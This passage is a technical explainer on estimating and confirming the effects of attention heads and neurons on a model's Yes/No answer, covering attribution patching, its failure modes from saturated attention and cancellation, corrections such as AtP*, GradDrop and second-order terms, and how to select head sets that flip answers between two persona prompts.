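Summing over positions is convenient, but it hides which positions contribute to the head's effect. Without the sum, each position gets its own score. Every position before the first word that differs between the personas scores exactly zero, because the activations there are the same for both. From that word on, a head might combine "lying" with "assistant" at the persona words, add information about the persona to the tokens of the question, or collect what the model needs at the answer position. The score is assigned to the position where the head writes its output, so it doesn't show which positions the head reads from.

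The formula also assumes that position $i$ in one prompt corresponds to position $i$ in the other. If the persona descriptions differ in length, the researcher can match the question and answer positions by counting back from the end, and leave the persona words out of the sum. Heads that act only on the persona words then get no score, but any head that carries information from those words to later positions still gets one. Since only attention heads move information between positions, every path from the persona words to the answer includes at least one such head.

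Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ran into the same limit using full activation patching. The model had to complete patterns of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeats either the first or the second. Wessel copied head outputs from the last position of prompts with ten examples to the last position of prompts with none. In Gemma 2-2B, copying 16 of the 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on the first rule and from 8% to 73% on the second. The recipient prompt was the same for both rules, so the copied outputs determined which rule the model followed. But Wessel could not test the heads that write at the third token of each example, because the recipient prompt had no examples.

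### Direct logit attribution

The first section split the logit difference into one term per component. For a head, this is direct logit attribution, and it counts only what the head writes straight to the logits. When persona B's output replaces persona A's, the direct effect is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(o_T^{B} - o_T^{A}\right)\cdot\left(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}\right)$$

where $T$ is the answer position and $\sigma$ is the divisor of the final normalisation, held fixed. No backward pass is necessary. As Kramár and colleagues note, the direct effect is zero at every position except the last, so a head that acts only on the persona words or the question can't show up at all.

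Comparing the direct effect with the total effect, which attribution patching estimates, shows how later components change the head's effect. If a head has a direct effect of −0.1 and a total effect of −0.9, it works mainly by changing what later components do. If the direct effect is −0.9 and the total is −0.3, later components probably undo most of the change.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used direct logit attribution only to shortlist attention heads. Their prompts contained 200 copies of two symbols in varying proportions, and they measured how much changing the proportions moved the logit difference between two answer words. In Pythia-410M, they ranked all 384 heads by the change in their direct effect, kept 192, cut these to 48 by intervening on one head at a time, and then searched for the best set of up to 12. They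 tested sets by ablation (zeroing the heads' outputs) and activation patching (replacing the outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite proportions), not by attribution patching.

Zeroing a single head removed 91% of the effect for one ordering of the symbols, but zeroing 12 heads removed only 66% for another. The same study also chose eight heads using symbolic prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers, then zeroed them on questions about which of two states had more reports supporting it, such as whether an item was open or closed. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. So heads found on very artificial Yes/No prompts can affect accuracy on more natural ones, though the model kept most of its accuracy.

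Li and colleagues allow for a difference between a head's direct effect and the effect of intervening on it, since later layers and the final normalisation can respond non-linearly. They prove that the error in their normalised scores is at most the size of this difference divided by the size of the effect under study. A difference of 0.2 would be 84% of the smallest effect in their main experiment (0.239) but 6% of the largest (3.184). For the same reason, a head's share of a small persona gap deserves little trust. Their shortlist could also have missed heads that act only through later heads. Attribution patching can find such heads.

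### Where a head reads from and what it carries

A head's output can differ between personas because the head reads from different positions, or because it finds something different at the same positions. If the two prompts line up, the change in its output splits exactly into three parts:

$$z_i^B - z_i^A = \sum_j (a_{ij}^B - a_{ij}^A)\,v_j^A + \sum_j a_{ij}^A\,(v_j^B - v_j^A) + \sum_j (a_{ij}^B - a_{ij}^A)(v_j^B - v_j^A)$$

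Multiplying each part by the gradient splits the head's score into three corresponding parts. The first is the effect of replacing only the attention pattern, and the second is the effect of replacing only the values. The third is nonzero only when both change.

For example, suppose a head at the answer position attends to the persona word and the question. Each value is reduced to one number, its contribution to the logit difference at full weight. Under persona A, the weights are 0.8 on the persona word and 0.2 on the question, and the values are +1 and 0. Under persona B, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, and the values are −1 and 0. The head's contribution goes from +0.8 to −0.2, a change of −1.0. Replacing only the pattern changes the contribution by −0.6, and replacing only the values changes it by −1.6. The third part, +1.2, brings the total to −1.0. Under persona B, the persona word's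 value lowers the logit difference, toward No, but the head gives that word little weight. Patching only the values would therefore overstate this head's part in the persona gap.

The attention pattern can change through the queries or the keys, and each has its own score, which is again the gradient times the change. Patching the query at the answer position tests whether the persona affects which words the head attends to from that position. Patching the key at a word tests whether the persona affects how much attention that word receives. Both estimates are less reliable than the estimate for $z$ because queries and keys act through the softmax, as the next section explains. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so copying them after the rotation between prompts of different lengths changes the pattern for reasons unrelated to the persona.

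Nanda suggests patching the attention weights. This gives a score for each pair of positions, such as the connection from "lying" to the answer, and skips the softmax. But replacing one weight at a time leaves weights that no longer sum to one. He also describes a version that needs only one prompt. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, which estimates, up to sign, the effect of setting that weight to zero. He calls this version janky but likes it because it works on any text. Like any zero ablation, it also picks up connections that have nothing to do with the persona.

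### Heads that share keys and values

In many recent models, several heads use the same keys and values, which saves memory. Wessel lists the numbers for three of them:

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 26 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 36 | 32 | 8 |

In Llama 3.1-8B, four heads share each value, so replacing a value changes the output of all four. Each head still has its own query, attention pattern and $z$, which is another reason to intervene at $z$.

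TransformerLens, Nanda's software library for this kind of work, gives every head its own copy of the shared matrices, so the same code works for all three models. A researcher can patch the value for one head without changing it for the other three. The four scores add up to the score for the shared value, because the gradient of a shared vector is the sum of the gradients of its copies. But a large score for one copy doesn't mean changing the shared value would have the same effect, since the other three heads may have the opposite effect.

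### Tracing a route with edge attribution patching

A layer-by-head table lists the heads that matter but doesn't show which of them feed into which. Syed and colleagues score these connections, or edges, with a method they call edge attribution patching. An edge runs from the output of an earlier head $u$ to the query, key or value input of a later head $w$. The score estimates what would happen if only that input received $u$'s output from the other persona, while everything else in the model still received the original:

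$$\hat\Delta_{u \to w} = \sum_i \left(o_{u,i}^{B} - o_{u,i}^{A}\right)\cdot \nabla_{x_{w,i}}\mathrm{LD}$$

Here $x_{w,i}$ is the residual vector at position $i$ that enters $w$ through that one input, and the gradient includes only effects that go through this input. Path patching is the exact counterpart of this estimate. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes it as intervening on one path while leaving the rest of the network untouched.

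One backward pass gives the gradients needed for all the edges. The input to $w$ is the sum of everything earlier components have written, so changing any term of the sum changes the input by the same amount. The gradient is therefore the same for every edge that ends at that input. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about 508,000 pairs of heads in different layers, or 1.5 million edges if queries, keys and values count separately. Testing them one by one would take 1.5 million forward passes per question. Edge attribution patching replaces these with dot products, although Kramár and colleagues calculate that with so many pairs the dot products can take more compute than the passes through the model that the method still needs.

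Edges between heads in different layers stay at one token position, because the residual stream doesn't move information between positions. A route from the persona words to the answer therefore alternates between edges and attention. For example, one head might read "lying" and write at the last token of the question. An edge at that token would lead into the value input of a later head, which reads the token from the answer position and writes to the logits. To find such a route, a researcher can start with the heads that have large direct effects on the answer, look for the strongest edges into them, and work backwards.

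Nanda did a similar analysis on the name-completion task. Several early heads, which respond to the name that occurs twice, fed into the value input of a head in layer 8. That head fed into the query inputs of name movers, including one in layer 9. So the layer-8 head carried information about the repetition to the end of the sentence, where it changed which name the later heads attended to. In a persona experiment, separating value inputs from query inputs would show whether the persona changes what a late head copies or where it attends.

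The scores of all the edges into an input add up to that input's score if the normalisation is held fixed and the MLP layers and the original token also count as starting points. A researcher can therefore work out how much of a late head's query score comes from each earlier component. Even if the edge from $u$ to $w$ has a score of zero, $u$ may still affect $w$ through a component in between.

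Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out by hand. They ranked the edges by their average absolute score across prompt pairs and compared the top ones with the known circuits. Edge attribution patching recovered the circuits better than ACDC, an automated search that uses real patches, on two of the tasks, and did worse than one version of ACDC on the third. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by hand are imperfect, so agreement with them is only partial evidence that the edges are right. They recommend running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which worked better than edge attribution patching alone on the task where they tried it.

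## Where the estimates go wrong, and how accurate they are

Attribution patching would be exact if the logit difference changed linearly as an activation moved from persona A's value to persona B's. Several parts of a transformer make this change nonlinear, sometimes so strongly that an important component gets a score near zero. Nanda argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. Attention is a clear exception, because activation patching can work well there while attribution patching misses almost all of the effect.

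### Saturated attention

Suppose a head at the answer position splits its attention between the persona word and the rest of the prompt. When only one score changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid, and the weight on the persona word is

$$a = \operatorname{sigmoid}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ measures how much better the query matches the persona word than the rest of the prompt. Let $s$ be 6 under persona A and −6 under persona B. The weight then falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a true change of about −0.995. The slope of the sigmoid is $a(1-a)$, which is only 0.0025 at $s = 6$, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.0025 × (−12), or about −0.03. That is too small by a factor of more than 30.

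Taking the gradient in persona B's run doesn't reveal the error. The slope at −6 is the same as at 6, so the estimate for the reverse swap is +0.03, exactly consistent with the first estimate. The slope halfway between −6 and 6 is 0.25, which gives an estimate of −3, about three times the true change.

A head that attends to the persona words under only one persona would be this hard case. The score for its output $z$ is still fair, because it uses the real outputs from both runs, which already include the change in attention. The error affects the scores for the head's queries and keys, and for every earlier component that acts through them. If an early head attends to the word "lying" and changes where a late head attends, the late head's output may score high while the early head scores near zero.

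Kramár and colleagues found this pattern in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, when they compared each component's true and estimated ranks on a pair of prompts about cities and countries. Many of the components that the estimate ranked far too low were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot.

Their repair is to compute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query at position $i$, they combine persona B's query with persona A's keys, which gives new weights $a'_{ij}$, and the estimate becomes

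$$\hat\Delta_Q = \sum_j (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\,\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{LD}}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

Suppose moving all the attention off the persona word lowers the logit difference by 2. The ordinary estimate for the query swap is then a change of −0.06, and the repaired estimate is −1.99. If persona A's logit difference is +1.2, only the repaired estimate predicts a flip.

Keys take more work because each position's key needs its own new softmax, and the compute for the obvious method grows with the cube of the prompt's length. But replacing one key leaves the other attention weights in the same proportions to each other, so a single number determines all the new weights. With this shortcut, correcting the estimates for every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes.

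The repair covers only the softmax directly after the patched query or key. In an ordinary layer-by-head table, the early head in the example still gets its score from the faulty slope. To recover that head, you can score the edge from it into the late head's query and recompute the attention weights there. Kramár and colleagues describe how to extend their repair to edges in this way.

MLP neurons also have flat regions, because their activation function levels off for strongly negative inputs. Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by patching the neuron after the activation function. Zhang and Wang provide indirect evidence that this works. A correction for curvature reduced the error by 56–67% for neurons patched before the activation function, but by only 2–7% for neurons patched after it, where little curvature remained.

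### Direct and indirect effects that cancel

Suppose swapping a head's output directly lowers the logit difference by 1.2, but the resulting changes in later layers raise it by 0.9, for a total effect of −0.3. If the gradient overestimates the later layers' contribution by 30%, it gives +1.17 for that part and −0.03 for the total, a tenth of the true effect.

Kramár and colleagues address this cancellation with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. If a head's indirect effect runs through layer 20, dropping layer 20 removes that effect and leaves the direct one. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of the estimates from all the passes, with a small adjustment because dropping the head's own layer always gives zero.

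In the example, with 32 layers and the whole indirect effect in one of them, the average is (1.2 + 30 × 0.03)/31, or about 0.07. This is more than twice the original estimate, which may be enough to get the head listed for checking, but still far below the true size of 0.3. The averaging also discards the sign. GradDrop can therefore help find a head, but it can't predict whether the head flips an answer.

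Some evidence suggests that cancellation causes real misses. In Pythia-12B, three neurons stood out among those that GradDrop recovered. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the miss, its indirect effects must have cancelled each other out.

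For a 32-layer model, GradDrop adds 32 backward passes per question, or about half that with some reuse of intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues call the method with both repairs AtP\*, and recommend it mainly for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces it. In that case, they recommend only the query and key repair for attention heads. A search for flips needs an estimate for each question, so averaging doesn't help there.

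### Normalisation

The model also normalises the residual vector before each attention or MLP layer. Kramár and colleagues work out how this affects the estimate in a toy model that consists only of the rescaling, $n/|n|$.

When vectors are rescaled to length 1, replacing (1, 0) with (0, 1) gives a true output of (0, 1), but the linear estimate is (1, 1). The estimate adds the new component without removing the old one, because a small change along the original vector's direction has no effect on the rescaled output. Nanda suggests treating the divisor as a constant in the backward pass, which gives the right answer here. But if the replacement is (2, 0), this makes the estimate worse. The true output is still (1, 0), as the ordinary gradient predicts, whereas the fixed divisor gives (2, 0).

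Holding the divisor fixed therefore helps when the two vectors have similar lengths but quite different directions, as they may when one replaces the entire residual stream. Replacing a single head's output usually changes the stream only a little, so the ordinary gradient tends to be better. Kramár and colleagues didn't test this on a real model.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests the role of normalisation more directly by comparing GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without normalisation layers and a normally fine-tuned control. Attribution patching of the residual stream was about equally inaccurate in all three, so normalisation doesn't seem to be the main reason the method fails there, at least in GPT-2 Small.

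### Large changes in the activation

The largest term the estimate omits, $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$, grows with the square of the change $\delta$, so doubling $\delta$ doubles the estimate but quadruples this part of the error.

Zhang and Wang show that for MLP neurons, most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, so it can't be predicted from the curvature of the non-linear function nearest to the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, with almost no correlation between the two (0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected.

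They propose computing the missing term directly. Differentiating the gradient once more along $\delta$ gives the product $H\delta$ without ever building the matrix $H$, and the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{2} = \nabla_a\mathrm{LD}\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

For the squared number that went from 1 to 3, a second-order correction adds 4 to the estimate of 4, giving exactly 8. For the saturated attention weight, it changes the estimate from −0.03 to only −0.21, while the true change is −0.995, because the correction still uses only information from the starting point, where the curve is nearly flat.

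The same term also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang's reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

The saturated weight scores about 6, a clear sign that its estimate is untrustworthy. In Pythia-410M, flagging components that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. The score uses the same second derivative as the correction, so once a head's score has been computed, correcting its estimate takes almost no extra computation.

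Attribution patching does underestimate some important heads in this way. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, head 11 in layer 4, which responds to a repeated name, had the 7th-largest exact effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

The correction can also overshoot. On the same task in Pythia-410M, where the changes in activation were unusually large, a single correction raised the error on the most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps and applying the correction at each lowered the error to 18%.

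### Measures with no slope

As the previous section mentioned, the KL divergence from the unpatched output gives every head a score of zero. So does any other measure that has its minimum at the starting run, such as the squared change in the logit difference. The answer itself, coded as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, also gives zero scores because it is flat everywhere except at the jump. The gradient therefore has to be taken of the logit difference that determines the answer.

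Probability saturates, as attention weights do. If persona A's logit difference is +6, the probability of Yes (counting only the two answers) is 0.9975. A patch that lowers the logit difference to −6 cuts that probability by 0.995, but the estimate from the slope at +6 is a drop of only 0.03. The logit difference avoids this non-linearity because it is linear in the final logits. Kramár and colleagues compared three measures on the name-completion task in Pythia-12B and saw little difference in how well attribution patching ranked components, so the choice of measure may matter less for finding heads than for estimating how far they move the answer.

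### Later heads that compensate

The backup heads described earlier can make another head's exact effect small, as well as its estimated effect. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with exact patches can't reveal heads that both methods miss for this reason. They expect GradDrop to help somewhat, since dropping the backup head's layer removes that head's response.

When the backup responds only to a large change, the estimate differs from the exact effect of patching. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to persona A's logit difference of +1.2, and a backup supplies 1.4 once the first head's output is removed. Removing the head then changes the logit difference by −0.6, to +0.6, so the answer stays Yes. If small changes don't trigger the backup, the gradient includes none of its response. The estimated change is therefore −2.0, which gives a logit difference of −0.8 and wrongly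 predicts a flip to No.

### Integrated gradients and relevance patching

A single slope fails when the slope changes along the way, so an obvious remedy is to measure it at several points. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from $a$ to $a'$. For one component, the full integral is exact:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla_a \mathrm{LD}(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt$$

Averaging slopes also works well for the saturated attention weight. Using the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps from 6 to −6 gives a predicted change of −1.005, compared with the true −0.995.

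This method takes a lot of compute because each head has its own path and every point on that path needs a separate run. With ten points and 1,024 heads, that is 10,240 runs per question, ten times as many as patching every head exactly. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models of eight billion parameters or more, and they didn't run it at that size.

EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) avoids this by changing all the activations together. It typically blends the two prompts' input vectors in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Five blends take five forward and five backward passes, however many heads or edges there are.

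But EAP-IG follows a different path from a single-head patch, because all the other heads move too. In the two-head toy model from the section on the estimate, suppose both outputs go from 1 to 0 in proportion to the blend. If a Yes needs both heads, the slope with respect to the first head falls from 3.5 to 0 along the path, and its score is −1.75. If either head is enough, the slope rises from 0 to 3.5, and the score is again −1.75. Yet in persona A's run, actually patching the first head changes the logit difference by −3.5 in the first case and by 0 in the second. EAP-IG divides the persona gap equally between the two heads, which is reasonable for finding heads that take part, but its scores don't show which heads would flip the answer alone.

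EAP-IG's results are also unstable when prompts or settings change, according to a variance analysis by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026) that Zhang and Wang cite. In a persona experiment, it would therefore be sensible to repeat the ranking on random subsets of the questions and see which heads stay near the top.

Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It uses the same number of passes as attribution patching, including a single backward pass, but replaces the local slope with coefficients from relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. For an activation function, for example, the coefficient can be the ratio of output to input, which depends less on whether the curve is flat at that exact point. Zhang and Wang say that RelP improves circuit discovery, but they left it out of their comparison because it works at a different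 granularity.

Zhang and Wang did include GIM, which also alters the backward pass, in this case through the softmax and normalisation. It was significantly worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single components on 12 of 13 tasks. They explain that GIM was designed to do well on the circuit scores of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which measure how faithfully a selected circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. A method can select a good circuit and still misjudge how far each head moves the answer, so a high ranking on the benchmark is weak evidence that a method can predict flips.

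### How close the estimates come to real patches

The most relevant measurement for heads in a large model comes from *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (2026), in which Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity on pattern puzzles such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. To find the heads that matter for the answer, they scrambled the pattern in the prompt, replaced one head's output at the last position with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, they did this with both real patches and the gradient estimate.

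The two sets of effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. The top-20 lists shared 95% of their heads, and the top-50 and top-150 lists about 90%. The Pearson correlation is much higher because it uses the sizes of the effects, so a few large ones dominate it. Spearman's uses only the ranks, so a move from rank 3,000 to 4,000 counts as much as a move from rank 1 to 1,001. If most heads have effects close to zero, tiny errors are enough to change their ranks and lower the Spearman correlation.

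Six invented heads are enough to reproduce the pattern:

| Head | Exact effect | Estimated effect | Exact rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.310 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 6 | 3 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.999, the Spearman correlation is 0.43, and the top-two lists are identical. The overlap at the top is the relevant measure for choosing which heads to test. None of these numbers measures whether the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were half the true effect, the Pearson correlation would be 1, but the estimates would fail to predict many flips.

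Pinier and colleagues caution that they checked only one model, and the result doesn't always carry over to others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and exact effects in models that take images and instructions and control robots, rather than answer questions. The effects are for layers, which are harder to estimate than heads. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.946 and a Spearman correlation of 0.972. In π0.5, the correlations were 0.089 and 0.097, neither significantly different from zero.

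Zhang and Wang measure the sizes of the effects. They take the five components with the largest exact effects and divide the average error on these by the range of all exact effects. Over 14 combinations of model and task, the error of plain attribution patching ran from 7% to 69%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Task | Attribution patching | With one correction | With five smaller corrections |
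|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Comparing numbers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The corrections help a great deal on the first two tasks but hardly at all on the third, the facts task. There, the second prompt had a random token in one position, which is a cruder change than swapping a name. However, the number task used the same kind of change, and its results were much better.

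An error of 20% can be enough to make a predicted flip wrong. In the previous section's invented table of heads, the effects ranged from −2.45 to +0.35, so an error of 20% of that range would be 0.56. The estimated logit difference after patching the layer 17 head was −0.35, which predicts No, but with an error of 0.56 the actual answer could still be Yes.

Kramár and colleagues instead judged the estimates by how many forward passes it takes to find the most important components when testing them in the estimated order. In Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text, which is mildly encouraging for persona prompts that share few words. They present no evidence on how well the estimated effect sizes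 match the actual ones.

They also report that AtP\* looked notably worse on name completion when the recipient was the corrupted prompt rather than the clean one, and had no satisfactory explanation. This isn't a general rule, since Pinier and colleagues used a corrupted recipient and still got good agreement among the top heads. With two personas, it is another reason to check the estimates in both directions.

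### Is it worth correcting the estimates?

In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared the accuracy and running time of several methods on the same hardware. They estimated the effects of all 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B. Error here means the sum of all errors divided by the sum of all exact effects. For recalling facts, the averages per layer were:

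| Method | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Exact patches for the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| AtP\* followed by exact patches | 1.72% | 2.69 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.70 |
| Integrated gradients (4 points) for 256 neurons | 1.76% | 73.31 |
| Guided correction | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Exact patches for all neurons | 0% | 53.43 |

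Integrated gradients took longer for 256 neurons than exact patches took for all 14,336. In a separate timing on attention heads, one second-order product took as long as about 15 exact patches. For a single component, running the patch is faster than either method and has no error. The second-order correction does take less compute than integrated gradients, as Zhang and Wang said when they presented it as the alternative for large models. AtP\* adds little in this comparison, as expected, because its query and key repair doesn't apply to neurons.

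The 1.83% error also looks surprisingly small next to the 61% that Zhang and Wang report for recalling facts in the same model. Their figure covers only the five largest effects and comes from different prompts, while the 1.83% is an average over thousands of neurons that each make a very small change.

The guided correction in the table is the new method. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the errors of many neurons on a given prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch 64 neurons chosen from across the range of estimates, take the median error and add it to the estimate of every neuron they haven't patched. They use the rest of their 256 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. On three tasks, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates.

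A second version learns each attention head's typical error from 50 prompts and uses it to correct estimates on later prompts. For average effects on recalling facts, it cut the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on name completion in one of them, it raised the error by 52%. It also has to be used on hundreds to thousands of prompts to make up for the time spent learning the errors. For analyses of 100 prompts, closer to the size of a typical persona experiment, measuring the largest estimated effects exactly was always a better use of time.

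An exact sweep of attention heads can be practical even with hundreds of questions. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact patches on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in 14 seconds. At that rate, testing all 1,152 of its heads would take about ten seconds per question, or just over half an hour for 200 questions.

### Bounding the effect of a missed head

When an exact sweep would take too much compute, Kramár and colleagues offer a way to bound how large an effect the search could have missed. They patch random groups of components, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%, and record how far each group moves the output. They estimate a component's effect as the average result of the groups that contain it minus the average of those that don't. This assumes that effects add up, so interactions between components can bias the estimate. A statistical test then uses these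 averages to put an upper bound, at 99% confidence for example, on the effect of any component outside the top 1,024.

One could compute such a bound on the logit difference and compare it with how strongly a persona prefers its answer. If persona A prefers Yes by 1.2 on a question and the bound for that question is 0.4, then probably no head outside the list can flip the answer by itself. Computing the bound for the average over many questions takes far fewer runs per question, but a bound on the average doesn't rule out a head that flips only a few answers.

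## From an estimated effect to a confirmed flip of the answer

Even the head with the largest estimated effect may not flip any answers. An answer flips only if patching changes the logit difference by more than the starting margin, which is how far the unpatched logit difference is from zero.

Patching one head rarely changes the answer enough to flip it, so a flip usually requires patching several. For a set of heads $S$, $\Delta(S)$ is the measured change when persona B's outputs replace the outputs of every head in $S$ in the same run. Attribution patching estimates $\Delta(S)$ by adding the heads' individual estimates, but this sum can be wrong even if each estimate is exact.

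### Why the effects don't simply add up

Suppose persona A's logit difference is +2.0 and three heads have estimated effects of −1.1, −0.8 and −0.6:

| Heads patched | Sum of estimates | Predicted logit difference | With an interaction of +0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 1 and 2 | −1.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −2.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |

Going by the sum, two heads fall just short and the third flips the answer to No. The last column adds an interaction between heads 1 and 2, which is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

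$$I(1,2) = \Delta(\{1,2\}) - \Delta(\{1\}) - \Delta(\{2\})$$

With an interaction of +0.7, the two heads together lower the logit difference by 1.2 instead of 1.9. Patching all three then leaves the logit difference at +0.2, so the answer does not flip.

An interaction like this arises easily when head 1 acts partly through head 2, because adding their separate effects counts the shared part twice. If −0.7 of head 1's −1.1 effect goes through head 2, head 1 contributes only −0.4 once both are patched. Head 2 contributes −0.8, so the combined effect is −1.2.

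Interactions between heads can make the sum of their estimates too small or too large. In the earlier toy model where either of two heads is enough for a Yes, each head's estimate in persona A's run is zero, but patching both lowers the logit difference by 3.5. In the version where a Yes needs both heads, each estimate is −3.5, so their sum is −7, twice the true joint effect.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured the size of interactions between MLP neurons in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz patched in activations from a question about the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") to move the answer from Scar, which is correct, to Simba. This setup has the same structure as a persona swap, with two prompts,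 two competing answers and a margin between them, although it involves no personas.

For each question, Yavuz ranked neurons by their attribution patching estimates and patched the top 300 to measure their actual effects. He kept the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate, then patched all 4,096 subsets of those 12. The sum of the neurons' separate effects, multiplied by a scale factor, explained 84–90% of the variation between subsets, so the ranking of subsets was mostly predictable. The scale factor was about 0.8, so a subset's effect was on average about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects.

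In the three-head example, a shortfall of a fifth turns −2.5 into −2.0, which brings the logit difference only to zero, so the answer doesn't flip. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold, so the shortfall presumably comes from many small interactions, and leaving out the few strongly interacting pairs wouldn't fix it. Yavuz was also adding up measured effects, whereas a sum of estimated effects would also include the errors described in the previous section.

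### From a ranking to a set of heads

All this suggests using the estimates only to decide the order in which to try heads, and patching the sets for real:

1. Split the questions into a selection half and a test half, with rephrasings of a question in the same half.
2. On the selection half, average each head's signed estimate, with the sign reversed wherever the persona gap is negative, and rank the heads by how far they move the answer towards persona B's.
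3. Patch the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads together. For each set, record the logits of Yes and No and the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the answer changes to persona B's.
4. Choose a set, freeze it, and measure its flip rate on the test half.

With 100 questions in the selection half, step 3 takes 500 patched runs, which is fewer than an exact sweep of all the heads takes on one question.

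There is some support for using separate measures for ranking and confirmation. *HydraHead* (2026), which selected heads with real patches, considers the linear estimate accurate enough to pick the top heads but not to measure the size of their effects. It also warns that backup heads make individual ranks noisy even when the selected set is stable. Pinier and colleagues found that their estimates agreed well with real patches among the top heads, but still zeroed growing sets of heads to see how the model's behaviour changed. When Li and colleagues ranked heads by single patches as a baseline, they also tested the chosen set as a whole on held-out data instead of adding up the single effects.

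Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show what growing the set can add. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a cue towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B." If the model switched to B, they patched heads at the answer position with their outputs from the prompt without the cue, and counted how often the correct answer came back. They ranked heads by how many of these flips each reversed alone, using full activation patching. On flips mostly kept out of the selection, the top heads together reversed:

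| Model | Top 8 heads | Top 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

In Llama, intervening on eight heads flips nearly as many answers as intervening on 16. In Qwen-2.5-14B, even 16 heads leave more than two fifths of the answers unchanged, so a researcher would have to describe the effect as spread out whether they stopped at eight heads or went on to 16. Reporting the whole curve of flip rate against number of heads is more informative than reporting only the best set.

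A fixed ranking can put two heads with the same function next to each other, so the second adds little. A greedy search avoids this by adding one head at a time, rerunning the model, and keeping the head only if the set improves. It takes more runs, and it still misses pairs that work only together, because neither head improves the set alone. Yavuz acknowledges the same weakness in his selection of neurons.

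### What a flip rate depends on

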